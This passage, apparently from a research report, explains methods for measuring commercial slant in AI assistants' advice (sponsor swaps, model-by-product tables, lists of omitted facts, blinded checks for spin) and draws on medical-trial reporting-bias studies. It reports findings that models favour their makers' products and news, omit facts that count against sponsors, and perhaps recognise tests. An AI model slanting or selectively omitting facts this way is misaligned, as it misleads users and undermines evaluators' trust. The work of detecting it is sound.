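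A tester can measure all this with a sponsor swap, provided that the assistant has a full catalogue to choose from. If she supplies only two laptops, the assistant has no alternatives to leave out. For each answer, she records which laptops appear, in which configuration, which attributes the answer compares, and whether any laptop is worse than the sponsored one in every respect. Before the test, she also defines an adequate laptop, perhaps as one that weighs at most 1.6 kg and has at least eight hours of battery life, and then records whether the cheapest adequate one appears in each answer. If it appears in 170 of 200 answers without a sponsor and in 110 of 200 with one, sponsorship has removed it from 30% of answers.

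These measures need little judgement, so they take less work and are more reliable than scoring tone. Deciding which configuration is the fair rival takes more thought, but the tester could follow Heres and colleagues and ask the Birch's maker.

Users can ask for a wider comparison themselves, such as a table of every flight. This helps only when there is a sensible alternative to list. *Just Ask for a Table* recommends this remedy but makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, such as payday loans.

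### A table of models and products

The sponsor swap doesn't work when the favoured company made the model. A tester can delete a sponsor from a system prompt, but she can't change the fact that Google made Gemini. She can still ask every company's model about every company's product and look for the pattern that Heres and colleagues found. The answers fill a provider-by-product table, with a row for each model and a column for each product. The diagonal contains each model's answers about its own maker's product.

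In this invented example, three AI companies each sell a subscription. The tester asks each assistant about each plan 200 times. Each cell shows how often the assistant recommends that plan to a student.

| | Nimbus's plan | Orchard's plan | Pike's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimbus's assistant | **75%** | 50% | 40% |
| Orchard's assistant | 70% | **75%** | 50% |
| Pike's assistant | 50% | 40% | **45%** |

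Pike's assistant favours Pike's plan, even though it recommends Nimbus's plan more often. It is stricter than Orchard's assistant, recommending Nimbus's plan 50% of the time against 70%. Orchard's assistant recommends Pike's plan 50% of the time, so with the same 20-point gap and no favouritism, Pike's assistant would recommend it about 30% of the time. It does so 45% of the time, which is 15 points more.

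The calculation assumes that each cell is a sum:

share = overall level + generosity of the assistant + appeal of the product + own-company premium

with the premium only on the diagonal. In a complete square table, the average premium is simply the mean of the diagonal cells minus the mean of the others, here 65% − 50% = 15 points. As with the circle of drugs, the tester doesn't need to know which plan is best. If Nimbus's plan really is excellent, it gains in all three rows and the premium stays the same.

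She still has to check whether the 15 points could be due to chance. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes a suitable test, although it addresses a different question, whether models prefer descriptions they wrote themselves. She matches the assistants to the companies in every possible way, recalculates the premium each time, and counts how many assignments give a premium at least as large as the real one. Three companies allow only six assignments. In the example, the true assignment gives the largest premium, which would happen by chance one time in six. A three-by-three table can therefore never pass the usual 5% threshold with this test, however often she repeats the questions. Four companies allow 24 assignments and five allow 120.

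Adding companies also helps more than adding repetitions. Żatuchin calculated that a five-by-five study with 200 trials per cell has a 66% chance of detecting a five-point premium. Running 3,000 trials per cell raises that chance to 85%, and using eight models with 200 trials per cell raises it to 86%.

### What testers have found

An early partial version of the table appears in *LLM Whisperer* (2024). When asked to recommend language models, Meta's Llama models named a Google model at least 7.84% of the time, while Google's Gemma did so only 2.56% of the time. For search engines and phones, Gemma seemed to favour Google's products more than Llama did. *LLM Whisperer* concluded that there was no bias towards the parent company but that the question deserved more study.

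Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 models for manipulative habits, including one they call brand bias. One of their prompts is a question about which chatbot is the best available today. They use a judge model to classify whether the answer makes the chatbot's own company, model or product "seem better in any way". The table shows the share of answers with brand bias for some of the models, according to three judges.

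| | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 54% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 50% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Average of all 14 | 29% | 19% | 15% |

The judges agree that OpenAI's two models showed the most brand bias, but their averages differ by a factor of two. Their agreement with human raters was also modest, with a kappa of 0.44 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The bigger problem is that *DarkBench* measures only how each model treats its own company and products. In 2024 GPT-4 was arguably among the best models, and an honest answer that said so would count as brand bias. Mistral 7B, a small model, had a much weaker claim. Without knowing how often other companies' models praised GPT-4, we can't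 say how much of its 64% was favouritism. The prompts were also written to provoke the behaviour, and all 14 models are now old.

Dubash and Friedler (2026) did take quality into account in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, a Web Science conference paper. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the companies' products for coding, mathematics, science, general knowledge and operational tasks, and compared the rankings with the products' benchmark scores. Models from all three companies ranked their own company's products higher than the benchmarks justified, by an average of 0.2 positions, and OpenAI's models did so most. A model would average 0.2 if it moved its maker up one place in one ranking out of five and matched the benchmarks in the other four.

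The effect is small, and its size depends on the benchmarks. Buyers also care about price, speed and reliability, so a ranking that reflects these could reasonably differ from the benchmark order. Comparing each model's ranking of a product with the rivals' rankings of the same product would avoid this problem, since all the rankings could reflect price.

The most thorough table covers bad news about companies, not their products. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked 25 questions about them, such as whether the story was a reason to cancel a subscription. Judge models scored how favourably each answer treated the company. Finke and Casper published their analysis plan in advance and adjusted for the model, story, question and judge. A premium of 1 would mean that a model treated its maker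 as favourably as possible and every other company as unfavourably as possible.

| Company | Own-company premium | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

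On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's premium is roughly 0.6 points and OpenAI's is about 0.14, which is too small for a reader to notice in one answer. At all four companies with a clear premium, the newest model had the smallest one. This may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. In a keyword search, 22% of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic expressed doubt that a story was genuine, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. Some answers from two of these models also told the user that Anthropic had made the model and that the user should discount the answer accordingly. No other model's answers did this.

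*Value Leakage* (2026) asks models how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years, and mentions that the user is thinking of investing in a particular AI company. The answer should not depend on the company, because the user's choice of shares does not affect whether the bubble bursts. Three Claude models gave a probability 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic. Two GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 1.2 points higher when the company was Google.

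These studies disagree on which company's models favor their own company most. OpenAI's models show the most favoritism when ranking products but come fourth on bad news, so results from one kind of question are a poor guide to another. Only *LLM Whisperer* covers the phones, browsers or cloud services that the larger companies also sell, and only in a brief check.

### When the table fails

The diagonal does not reveal a slant that all the models share. Suppose Nimbus pays for hundreds of flattering articles and all three assistants read them, so that its whole column rises by 20 points. The average premium is still 15, and Nimbus appears to have a better plan. Shared training data could do the same for a famous brand. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible case, in which models rate AI above other plausible options when they give advice on matters such as careers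 and investments. If every model oversells AI, a table of only AI products can't reveal it. In Żatuchin's data, all five models shared a preference for GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, but the average premium for a model's own text was about two points and could easily be chance.

Conversely, the diagonal can stand out for innocent reasons. A company that cares about caution may train a cautious assistant and sell a cautious product, and the assistant will then honestly prefer that product. The assistant may also know its maker's products better. A tester can investigate by changing who the model thinks it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr et al., 2025) reports that models' favouritism followed the identity they had been given, not their true one. Shared values can't explain that, because the model's training stayed the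 same when its supposed maker changed. This is close to a sponsor swap, with identity in place of payment. The result also suggests that a tester could miss favouritism by querying a model without its usual system prompt, because the model may then not know which company made it.

Finally, the tester needs to know which cell of the table to check. If an assistant's company has a secret deal with an airline, the favoured cell lies off the diagonal, and she has no reason to single it out. If the deal is public, she can mark that cell before collecting any answers and calculate its premium the same way as Pike's.

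## Omission

Omissions are harder to detect than unfair comparisons, which a careful reader can see and question. Finding an omitted fact requires a record of what the answer could have said.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains why omissions are hard to detect in AI-written summaries of hospital records. A reviewer can check a statement in the summary by looking for support in the patient's chart, but to find an omission, she has to read the whole chart, decide which facts matter, and see which of them the summary lacks. Omissions are also common. In an evaluation the paper cites, clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements in 147 summaries.

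Medical researchers had the same problem with drug trials, because they couldn't tell from a journal article which trials a company had shelved or which outcomes it had dropped. They found records of both in regulators' files, ethics committees' archives, public registries and, occasionally, documents that companies had to hand over in court.

### The regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, and then report the results using those methods. It also submits the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check the analysis. So the company can't leave out a disappointing trial or switch to a more flattering outcome later.

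Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, checked the medical journals against the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They looked for an article on each trial. If they found none through databases or reference lists, they contacted the drug's maker, and as a last resort sent a certified letter with a deadline.

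| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials described in published articles, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by about a third. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held articles back or journals had rejected them.

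Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same main title, for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, seven appeared with their disappointing results, six never appeared, and two appeared only in a joint article that presented them as a success. That article combined the two trials and changed the method for handling patients who dropped out. Turner and colleagues instead combined the results from the planned analyses and found a benefit of 0.10 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28).

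Seven out of 15 is 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The journals also exaggerated the average benefit less, by 0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.10, and the exaggeration disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. For the two newest drugs, the journals matched the FDA's files.

Trial registration probably contributed to this improvement. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it until journals began to require registration in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and added a public database of results. But antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity, so companies might have changed their habits anyway. Enforcement of the 2007 law has been weak, and more than $5 billion in fines had gone uncollected by the time of the 2022 article.

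### Plans against papers

A company or university can publish a trial and still leave out part of it. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) searched the paper files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, which keep the protocol of every trial they approve. They found both a protocol and at least one article for 102 trials approved in 1994 and 1995. They listed every outcome that the protocols or articles mentioned, 3,736 in all, and checked how fully the articles reported each one.

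For outcomes that measured benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high when the result was statistically significant as when it was not. For harms, they were 4.7 times as high. Of the 82 trials with a stated primary outcome, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between protocol and article. Some articles demoted or omitted the planned primary outcome, and others promoted a new one in its place, a practice researchers call outcome switching.

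Chan and colleagues also asked the people who had run the trials whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 at first said no, although their own protocols showed otherwise. Asking an AI assistant whether it has left anything out is unlikely to be more reliable.

The size of the bias was not significantly related to who funded the trial. The analysis was exploratory, and only 50 trials had usable data on benefits and 18 on harms, so it can't rule out a difference. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute every omission to a sponsor, since researchers without company money have their own reasons to prefer a success.

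By 2015 anyone could look up many trial plans online. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of that year. For each trial, they listed the outcomes that a protocol or registry entry had specified before the trial began, then looked for them in the article. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes. The team accepted any change declared in the article, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan.

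Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting guideline that the articles broke. Comparing one article with its plan took between one and seven hours, which is probably one reason so few people do it.

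### Inside one company

The FDA's files are of little use when a company doesn't apply for approval. Parke-Davis, later part of Pfizer, sold gabapentin (Neurontin) as an epilepsy drug and also tested it for migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain. American doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA has not approved, and published articles can encourage them to. Consumers and health insurers later sued Pfizer for fraud over its marketing of gabapentin, and the company's internal documents became public.

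In *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) examined more than 20,000 pages. A 1996 marketing assessment recommended running migraine trials only for publication, and publishing the results "if positive". The company had sponsored 21 trials for the four uses. Eight were never published, including all six on nociceptive pain, which is caused by tissue injury. NEJM Clinician summarises an earlier comparison of 12 published reports with the trial plans, which found that the primary outcomes in eight reports differed from those planned.

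In February 2000, an internal company report recorded negative findings from a trial on nerve pain. The company submitted an article on the trial two years later, and two journals rejected it. In the meantime, a medical-writing firm had drafted a review article for the company that pooled the trial with others. The published review covered five company trials and claimed an overall benefit, so readers could see data from the failed trial without learning that it had failed.

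Vedula, Li and Dickersin (2013), in *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, found that even the number of randomly assigned patients differed between the internal report and the publication in 3 of 10 trials. For one trial in bipolar disorder, the internal report gave 42 patients and the article 25.

Kay Dickersin, an author of both studies, had prepared an expert report for the lawyers suing Pfizer. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, Pfizer pointed out that the earlier comparison came from that litigation and denied trying to mislead doctors. Whatever the motive, articles were missing and outcomes were changed, though a company that ended up in court may not be typical. Internal reports have also changed conclusions about other drugs. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* cites the antidepressant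 reboxetine, for which the published trials overstated the benefit over placebo by up to 115%.

### Inferring what is missing

Researchers without such a record have tried to infer the missing trials from the published ones. A funnel plot shows each trial as a dot, with trials that found a larger benefit further to the right and trials with more patients higher up. The results of small trials vary more by chance, so the dots should spread out towards the bottom, like an upside-down funnel. If companies have shelved small trials with poor results, the lower left corner will be empty.

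A test for excess significance uses the power of each trial, which is its chance of finding a statistically significant benefit if the drug works as well as the published trials suggest. Adding up these chances gives the number of successes to expect:

expected successes = power₁ + power₂ + power₃ + …

If far more of the published trials succeeded than that, some failures are probably missing or disguised.

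The antidepressant trials are a good test of both methods because the FDA's files include the unpublished trials. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* presents 12 funnel plots of the published data, and none looks lopsided, although 23 trials were missing. A likely reason is that the missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153, so they didn't leave gaps at the bottom of the funnel. With an average of about four published trials per drug, a gap would have been hard to see anyway.

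A test for excess significance would have done better here. If the true benefit is 0.41 standard deviations, as the journals implied, a trial with 153 patients has about a 72% chance of a positive result. About 37 of 51 trials should then be positive, but the journals reported 48. With the FDA's figure of 0.31, the chance is 48%, close to the 51% of trials that the FDA judged positive. This rough calculation treats every trial as if it had the median number of patients, split evenly between drug and placebo. The excess gives good reason to suspect selective reporting, but the test can't identify the missing trials. In their 2008 article, Turner and colleagues warned that no available test was known to reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

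Someone testing an AI model mostly doesn't need these methods, since she can collect and keep all the answers herself. The methods also work on a collection of studies, so she can't use them to find what is missing from a single answer.

Methods for detecting unpublished trials could still be useful if companies publish tests of their own assistants. Suppose a company reports 100 independent comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored answers, and none shows a significant difference. Even an assistant with no slant would show one in about 5% of comparisons at the usual threshold, so the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The company has probably left some comparisons out. But this method needs dozens of comparable tests, and an outsider who can use the assistant would learn more by running her own.

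### Writing the list

For AI answers, the tester has to create the record herself. Before she sees any answers, she lists the material facts for each question, meaning those likely to change a reasonable user's choice. She then counts how often each fact appears when a product has a sponsor and when it doesn't. The list corresponds to a trial's protocol, and the answers without a sponsor are the closest equivalent to the FDA's files, because they show what the same model includes when nobody pays.

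HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is a good model for such lists. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes one thing a response should or shouldn't do and carries positive or negative points, and that a grader marks it as met or not met. Some criteria cover completeness, so an accurate answer can still lose points for what it leaves out.

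To measure slant, the tester should use the scores on the separate criteria and ignore the total. The total may stay the same if sponsorship adds a fact in the sponsor's favour and removes one that counts against the sponsor.

People who know the subject should write the list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that judge models were about 27% more accurate on one benchmark when they used criteria from experts rather than from a model. Lin and colleagues found a cheaper source of expertise in summaries clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of a record a clinician would include in a summary. A language model then checked whether an AI-written summary covered the 100 highest-ranked sentences.

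Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model had judged importance instead. A tester could use a similar method for AI answers about laptops by counting how many independent reviewers mention each fact, provided the makers hadn't paid for the reviews.

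She also needs to make sure the assistant has the facts, since it can't mention a battery test it has never seen. The simplest way is to put a full data sheet for each product in the context. If the assistant searches the web instead, a fact may be missing because a paid article left it out, so she should save the pages it fetched.

### Ten facts and two conditions

Suppose the tester surveys students and chooses ten facts about the Alder and the Birch, some of them new to this example. She asks the student's question 200 times with no sponsor and 200 times with the Alder's maker as the sponsor. The results, which are invented, show the share of answers that mention each fact.

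| Fact | Favours | No sponsor | Alder sponsored | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder is 0.4 kg lighter | Alder | 84% | 88% | +4 |
| Alder has a brighter screen | Alder | 62% | 70% | +8 |
| Alder has no fan noise | Alder | 30% | 36% | +6 |
| Alder charges faster | Alder | 22% | 26% | +4 |
| Birch costs $300 less | Birch | 96% | 94% | −2 |
| Birch runs four hours longer | Birch | 88% | 60% | −28 |
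| Birch has a longer warranty | Birch | 46% | 24% | −22 |
| Birch's battery is $150 cheaper to replace | Birch | 34% | 12% | −22 |
| Birch's memory is upgradable | Birch | 28% | 20% | −8 |
| Both run the university's software | Neither | 40% | 40% | 0 |

A tester who checked only whether the assistant gives the price would find almost no change. The losses are in battery life, the warranty and the cost of a new battery. On average, facts that favour the Alder rise from 49.5% to 55%, and facts that favour the Birch fall from 58.4% to 42%. The overall tilt is

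(55 − 49.5) − (42 − 58.4) = 5.5 + 16.4 = 21.9 points

This is also the change in the inclusion score of Giannouris and colleagues, from about −0.09 to 0.13.

With 200 answers in each condition, the change for a single fact has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The three large drops far exceed that, but the other changes could all be due to chance. As in a trial with many outcomes, testing ten facts also raises the risk that at least one will seem to change by chance, to about 40% if the facts vary independently. The tester can avoid switching outcomes by naming the overall tilt as her main measure before she starts.

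A third condition, with the Birch's maker as the sponsor, helps explain the drops. If the assistant mentions battery life less often whichever maker pays, the extra sentence in the system prompt may be making its answers shorter. If the drop occurs only when the Alder's maker pays, shorter answers don't explain it.

The recommendation itself could also explain some of the drop, because an assistant that recommends the Alder has less reason to list the Birch's merits. To check, the tester can compare only the answers that recommend the Alder in each condition. If the sponsored ones omit battery life more often, the change in recommendation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But these two groups are no longer a random split, so she should treat the difference as suggestive evidence.

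### Limited space and the tester's judgement

Any short answer has to omit something, even an expert's, and a company could raise this as an objection. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2,500 medical cases from Chinese practice and gave each one 30 criteria for a good answer. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that these met an average of about 10 criteria, or 34%, so by an absolute standard they left out about two-thirds of what mattered.

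The measure of slant compares sponsored answers with unsponsored ones. In the laptop example, the average answer without a sponsor already leaves out 4.7 of the ten facts, and none of that counts as slant. The slant is the loss of the Birch's advantages when the Alder's maker pays, and a word limit doesn't explain why those facts should go first. Researchers have also used lack of space to excuse omissions from trial reports. Of the 23 who gave Chan and colleagues reasons for leaving out benefit outcomes, seven blamed lack of space in the journal. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* also lists space among the most common reasons, yet the odds of being non-significant were twice as high for incompletely reported outcomes as for fully reported ones.

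Testers still need to account for length, because a longer answer has room for more facts. HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench with 525 cases from clinicians' work, has a length-adjusted score. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses that score because length can influence automated grading. Testers can record the length of each answer and check whether the tilt remains among answers of similar length.

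Measuring only the difference between conditions misses whatever the assistant leaves out of both. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the texts supported, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three did so in 26 to 73% of cases. The models could turn a finding about one group of patients into a claim about everyone by dropping the detail that limited it. The odds of containing broad generalisations were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries by people. No sponsor was involved, but the missing limits could still make a drug look better than it is. The tester should therefore report separately any material fact that rarely appears in either condition.

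The other objection is that somebody has to decide what belongs on the list and whether an answer mentions it, and experts disagree about such things. At least one of two clinicians confirmed 141 omissions for Lin and colleagues' method, but both confirmed only 71 of them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response.

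But only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts came from some physicians being generally stricter than others. Most of it was specific to the case. If the graders don't know who the sponsor is, this disagreement adds noise to both conditions, and the tester can reduce it by collecting more answers. The laptop list should also be easier to grade than HealthBench, where most of the criteria that Borgohain and Mariathas examined call for a value judgement. The tester must still decide beforehand whether "good battery life" counts as mentioning the four-hour difference.

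She should ask both the students and the Birch's maker what belongs on the list, because a missing fact can hide the slant, while a trivial one only dilutes the average. While reading the answers, she may still notice that the sponsored ones never mention a recall of the Alder's charger, a fact nobody had put on the list. If she adds it without saying so, she is doing what Goldacre and colleagues found trial researchers doing. She can instead declare the addition and test it on 400 new answers, whereas a trial team would have to recruit new patients.

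## Framing and spin

An assistant can mention every fact on the tester's list and still push the student towards the Alder, as it did when it called one laptop "featherlight" and the other "hefty". Medical researchers have measured how common such spin is and how it affects readers.

### Where spin appears

According to Yavchitz (2016), Horton introduced the word "spin" into the medical literature to describe "the conscious and unconscious tricks of authorial rhetoric". Later definitions also leave the motive open, which makes them easy to apply to a language model. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, list three recognised forms of spin. Misleading reporting includes omitting and switching outcomes. Inappropriate interpretation means drawing a conclusion that the numbers don't support, even if the article reports them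 correctly. Inappropriate extrapolation means applying a conclusion to patients the trial did not cover.

Suppose the company's new blood-pressure pill turns out no better than the older drug. The authors could play down the comparison and stress that blood pressure fell by 10 points in the patients who took the pill. They could report the comparison and still conclude that the pill is "an effective new option". Or they could recommend it to pregnant women, though none took part. The first trick works because patients often improve during a trial whatever they take. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that 40 of 87 articles focused on changes within a group instead of the difference between groups.

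Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, looked for spin in trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Spin is easiest to recognise in these trials because presenting one as a success goes beyond its main result. The team found 72 such trials among 616 reports published in December 2006, and two readers checked each of the 72.

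| Part of the article | Reports with spin, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract, results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text, results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text, discussion | 31 (43%) |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 (50%) |

Spin was most common in the conclusions of the abstract, where the most readers see it. Ajdovec and colleagues summarise later audits in other fields, which found spin in 47 to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

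Sponsorship can't account for all spin. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports spin in 31 of 59 trials and no association between spin and funding source. A count of spin in sponsored articles is therefore hard to interpret without the same count in independent ones.

### What spin does to readers

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment, called SPIIN, on the effect of spin. The researchers chose cancer trials with a non-significant main result and spin in the abstract's conclusion, and rewrote each abstract without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all with experience of running, publishing or reviewing research, to read one abstract with or without the spin.

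The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 3.6 for abstracts with spin and 2.9 for those without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference of 0.71 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.07 to 1.35. Clinicians who read the version with spin also rated the trial as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong but still rated the treatment as more likely to help.

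Shinohara (2017) ran a similar experiment with 622 primary care physicians in Japan and found no effect on their ratings of the treatment (a difference of 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.42). The SPIIN team had edited every part of the abstract, including which results it reported, whereas Shinohara's team changed only the conclusion and stated the main result clearly in both versions. The physicians who read the overstated conclusions also rated them as less valid. Readers who can see the main result may discount an inflated conclusion.

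The experiment doesn't establish this, though it would be good news. The two confidence intervals overlap, so a small effect would fit both studies. Some of Shinohara's overstatements were also mild. One of the five conclusions said there was strong evidence that the treatment did not relieve the main symptoms, then mentioned possible small improvements in sleep and mood.

Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) used much heavier spin in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*. They invented a trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil, and wrote four versions of its abstract. Naranex did better by 1.31 points in all four, but the difference was barely significant in two (p = 0.04) and not quite significant in the other two (p = 0.06). One abstract in each pair had spin, such as the phrase "much better" and a focus on favourable subgroups.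 The 297 readers, mostly health students, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Naranex was better.

| Median agreement | No spin | Spin |
|---|---|---|
| Significant result | 7 | 7 |
| Non-significant result | 1 | 6 |

Spin nearly reversed readers' opinion when the result was non-significant, but it could not increase their agreement when the result was significant, because they already agreed completely. The 1 in the bottom row is also a misreading, because the estimate still favoured Naranex and p = 0.06 is hardly different from p = 0.04. The readers seem to have based their answer on the words "no statistically significant difference", which did not appear in the spun abstract.

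Most users of an AI assistant are not clinicians, so experiments with the public are more relevant. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, 900 patients and carers read news stories about drug studies, with or without spin. Boutron and colleagues found that spin raised the perceived benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points out of 10, depending on the type of study. This is two to three times the difference found in SPIIN, although SPIIN used different texts as well as different readers.

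### Conclusions that don't match the results

Researchers can also detect spin by judging a study's results and conclusions separately and checking whether they agree. In the 2017 version of the Cochrane review, results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83.

*Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007) applied this check to 124 meta-analyses of blood-pressure drugs. A meta-analysis's results counted as favourable if they statistically favoured the drug, and its conclusions counted as favourable if its authors supported the drug. Forty-nine of the meta-analyses had financial ties to a single drug company.

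Those 49 were no more likely than the others to have favourable results. But 45 of them (92%) reached favourable conclusions, while only 27 (55%) had favourable results, so at least 18 endorsed a drug without a significant result to support it. After adjustment for quality, the odds of a favourable conclusion were 5.1 times as high with ties to one company as without (confidence interval 1.5 to 16.9). In meta-analyses with nonprofit funding, results and conclusions agreed very well. The numbers in the company-linked articles may have been sound, in which case readers could have relied on them and skipped the conclusions.

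The weak point is the coding. One researcher, who knew about the financial ties, coded all the meta-analyses, and a second, who did not, coded 24 of them. They agreed well on results (kappa 0.74) but only moderately on conclusions (0.60). A reader's letter to the journal, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), gives an example. Yank and colleagues had coded one article as favouring the drug losartan, although its discussion opened by calling losartan and three rivals comparable. The letter writer disclosed that their company writes manuscripts for drug firms, but the example is still valid.

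A few such cases would matter, because only four of the 49 conclusions were not favourable. The unadjusted odds ratio was 4.1, but it would have fallen to about 2.2 if a blinded coder had moved three of the 45 favourable conclusions to "neutral" and changed nothing else. A mismatch can also be justified. If a new drug works as well as the old one and has fewer side effects, researchers can fairly recommend it without a significant advantage on the main outcome.

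A later comparison, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, reports that 40% of industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the experimental drug without reservations, compared with 22% of the others. Only four meta-analyses in each group did so, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Hiding the verdict

A tester can run the same check on AI answers, and she can blind her raters from the start. She first removes the recommendation and every loaded word from each answer and replaces the laptops' names with letters. The "featherlight" answer then begins, "Laptop A costs $1,150, weighs 1.1 kg and has a 500-nit screen." Raters who know what the student needs, but not who the sponsor is, read these facts and choose a laptop. Other raters read the complete answer and record which laptop it recommends.

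Here are some invented results for 200 answers in each condition. The first row repeats the 25-point slant from the earlier example.

| | No sponsor | Alder sponsored | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recommends the Alder | 40% | 65% | +25 |
| Raters choose the Alder from the stated facts | 38% | 45% | +7 |
| Gap between the two | 2 | 20 | +18 |

In this check, seven of the 25 points of slant come from the choice of facts, since the facts in the sponsored answers make a slightly better case for the Alder. The other 18 come from verdicts that go beyond the facts. This split could help a developer, because asking the model for more complete information would mainly reduce the first seven points.

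If the raters care more about weight than the student does, most of that error cancels out between the two conditions.

The check misses an answer that omits the Birch's battery life and then recommends the Alder, because the answer's verdict fits the facts it gives. The tester still needs her list of material facts to catch this. She also removes "featherlight" before the raters see anything, so she can't learn how the word affects readers. She can test that by copying SPIIN's design, giving one group of students the original answer and another group the same facts in plain words, then asking both how good the Alder is.

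A judge model could rate the answers more cheaply, but it may read more into the text than a student would. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated scientific conclusions higher than lay people and experts did. The tester should compare the judge with human raters on a sample of answers before relying on it.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot

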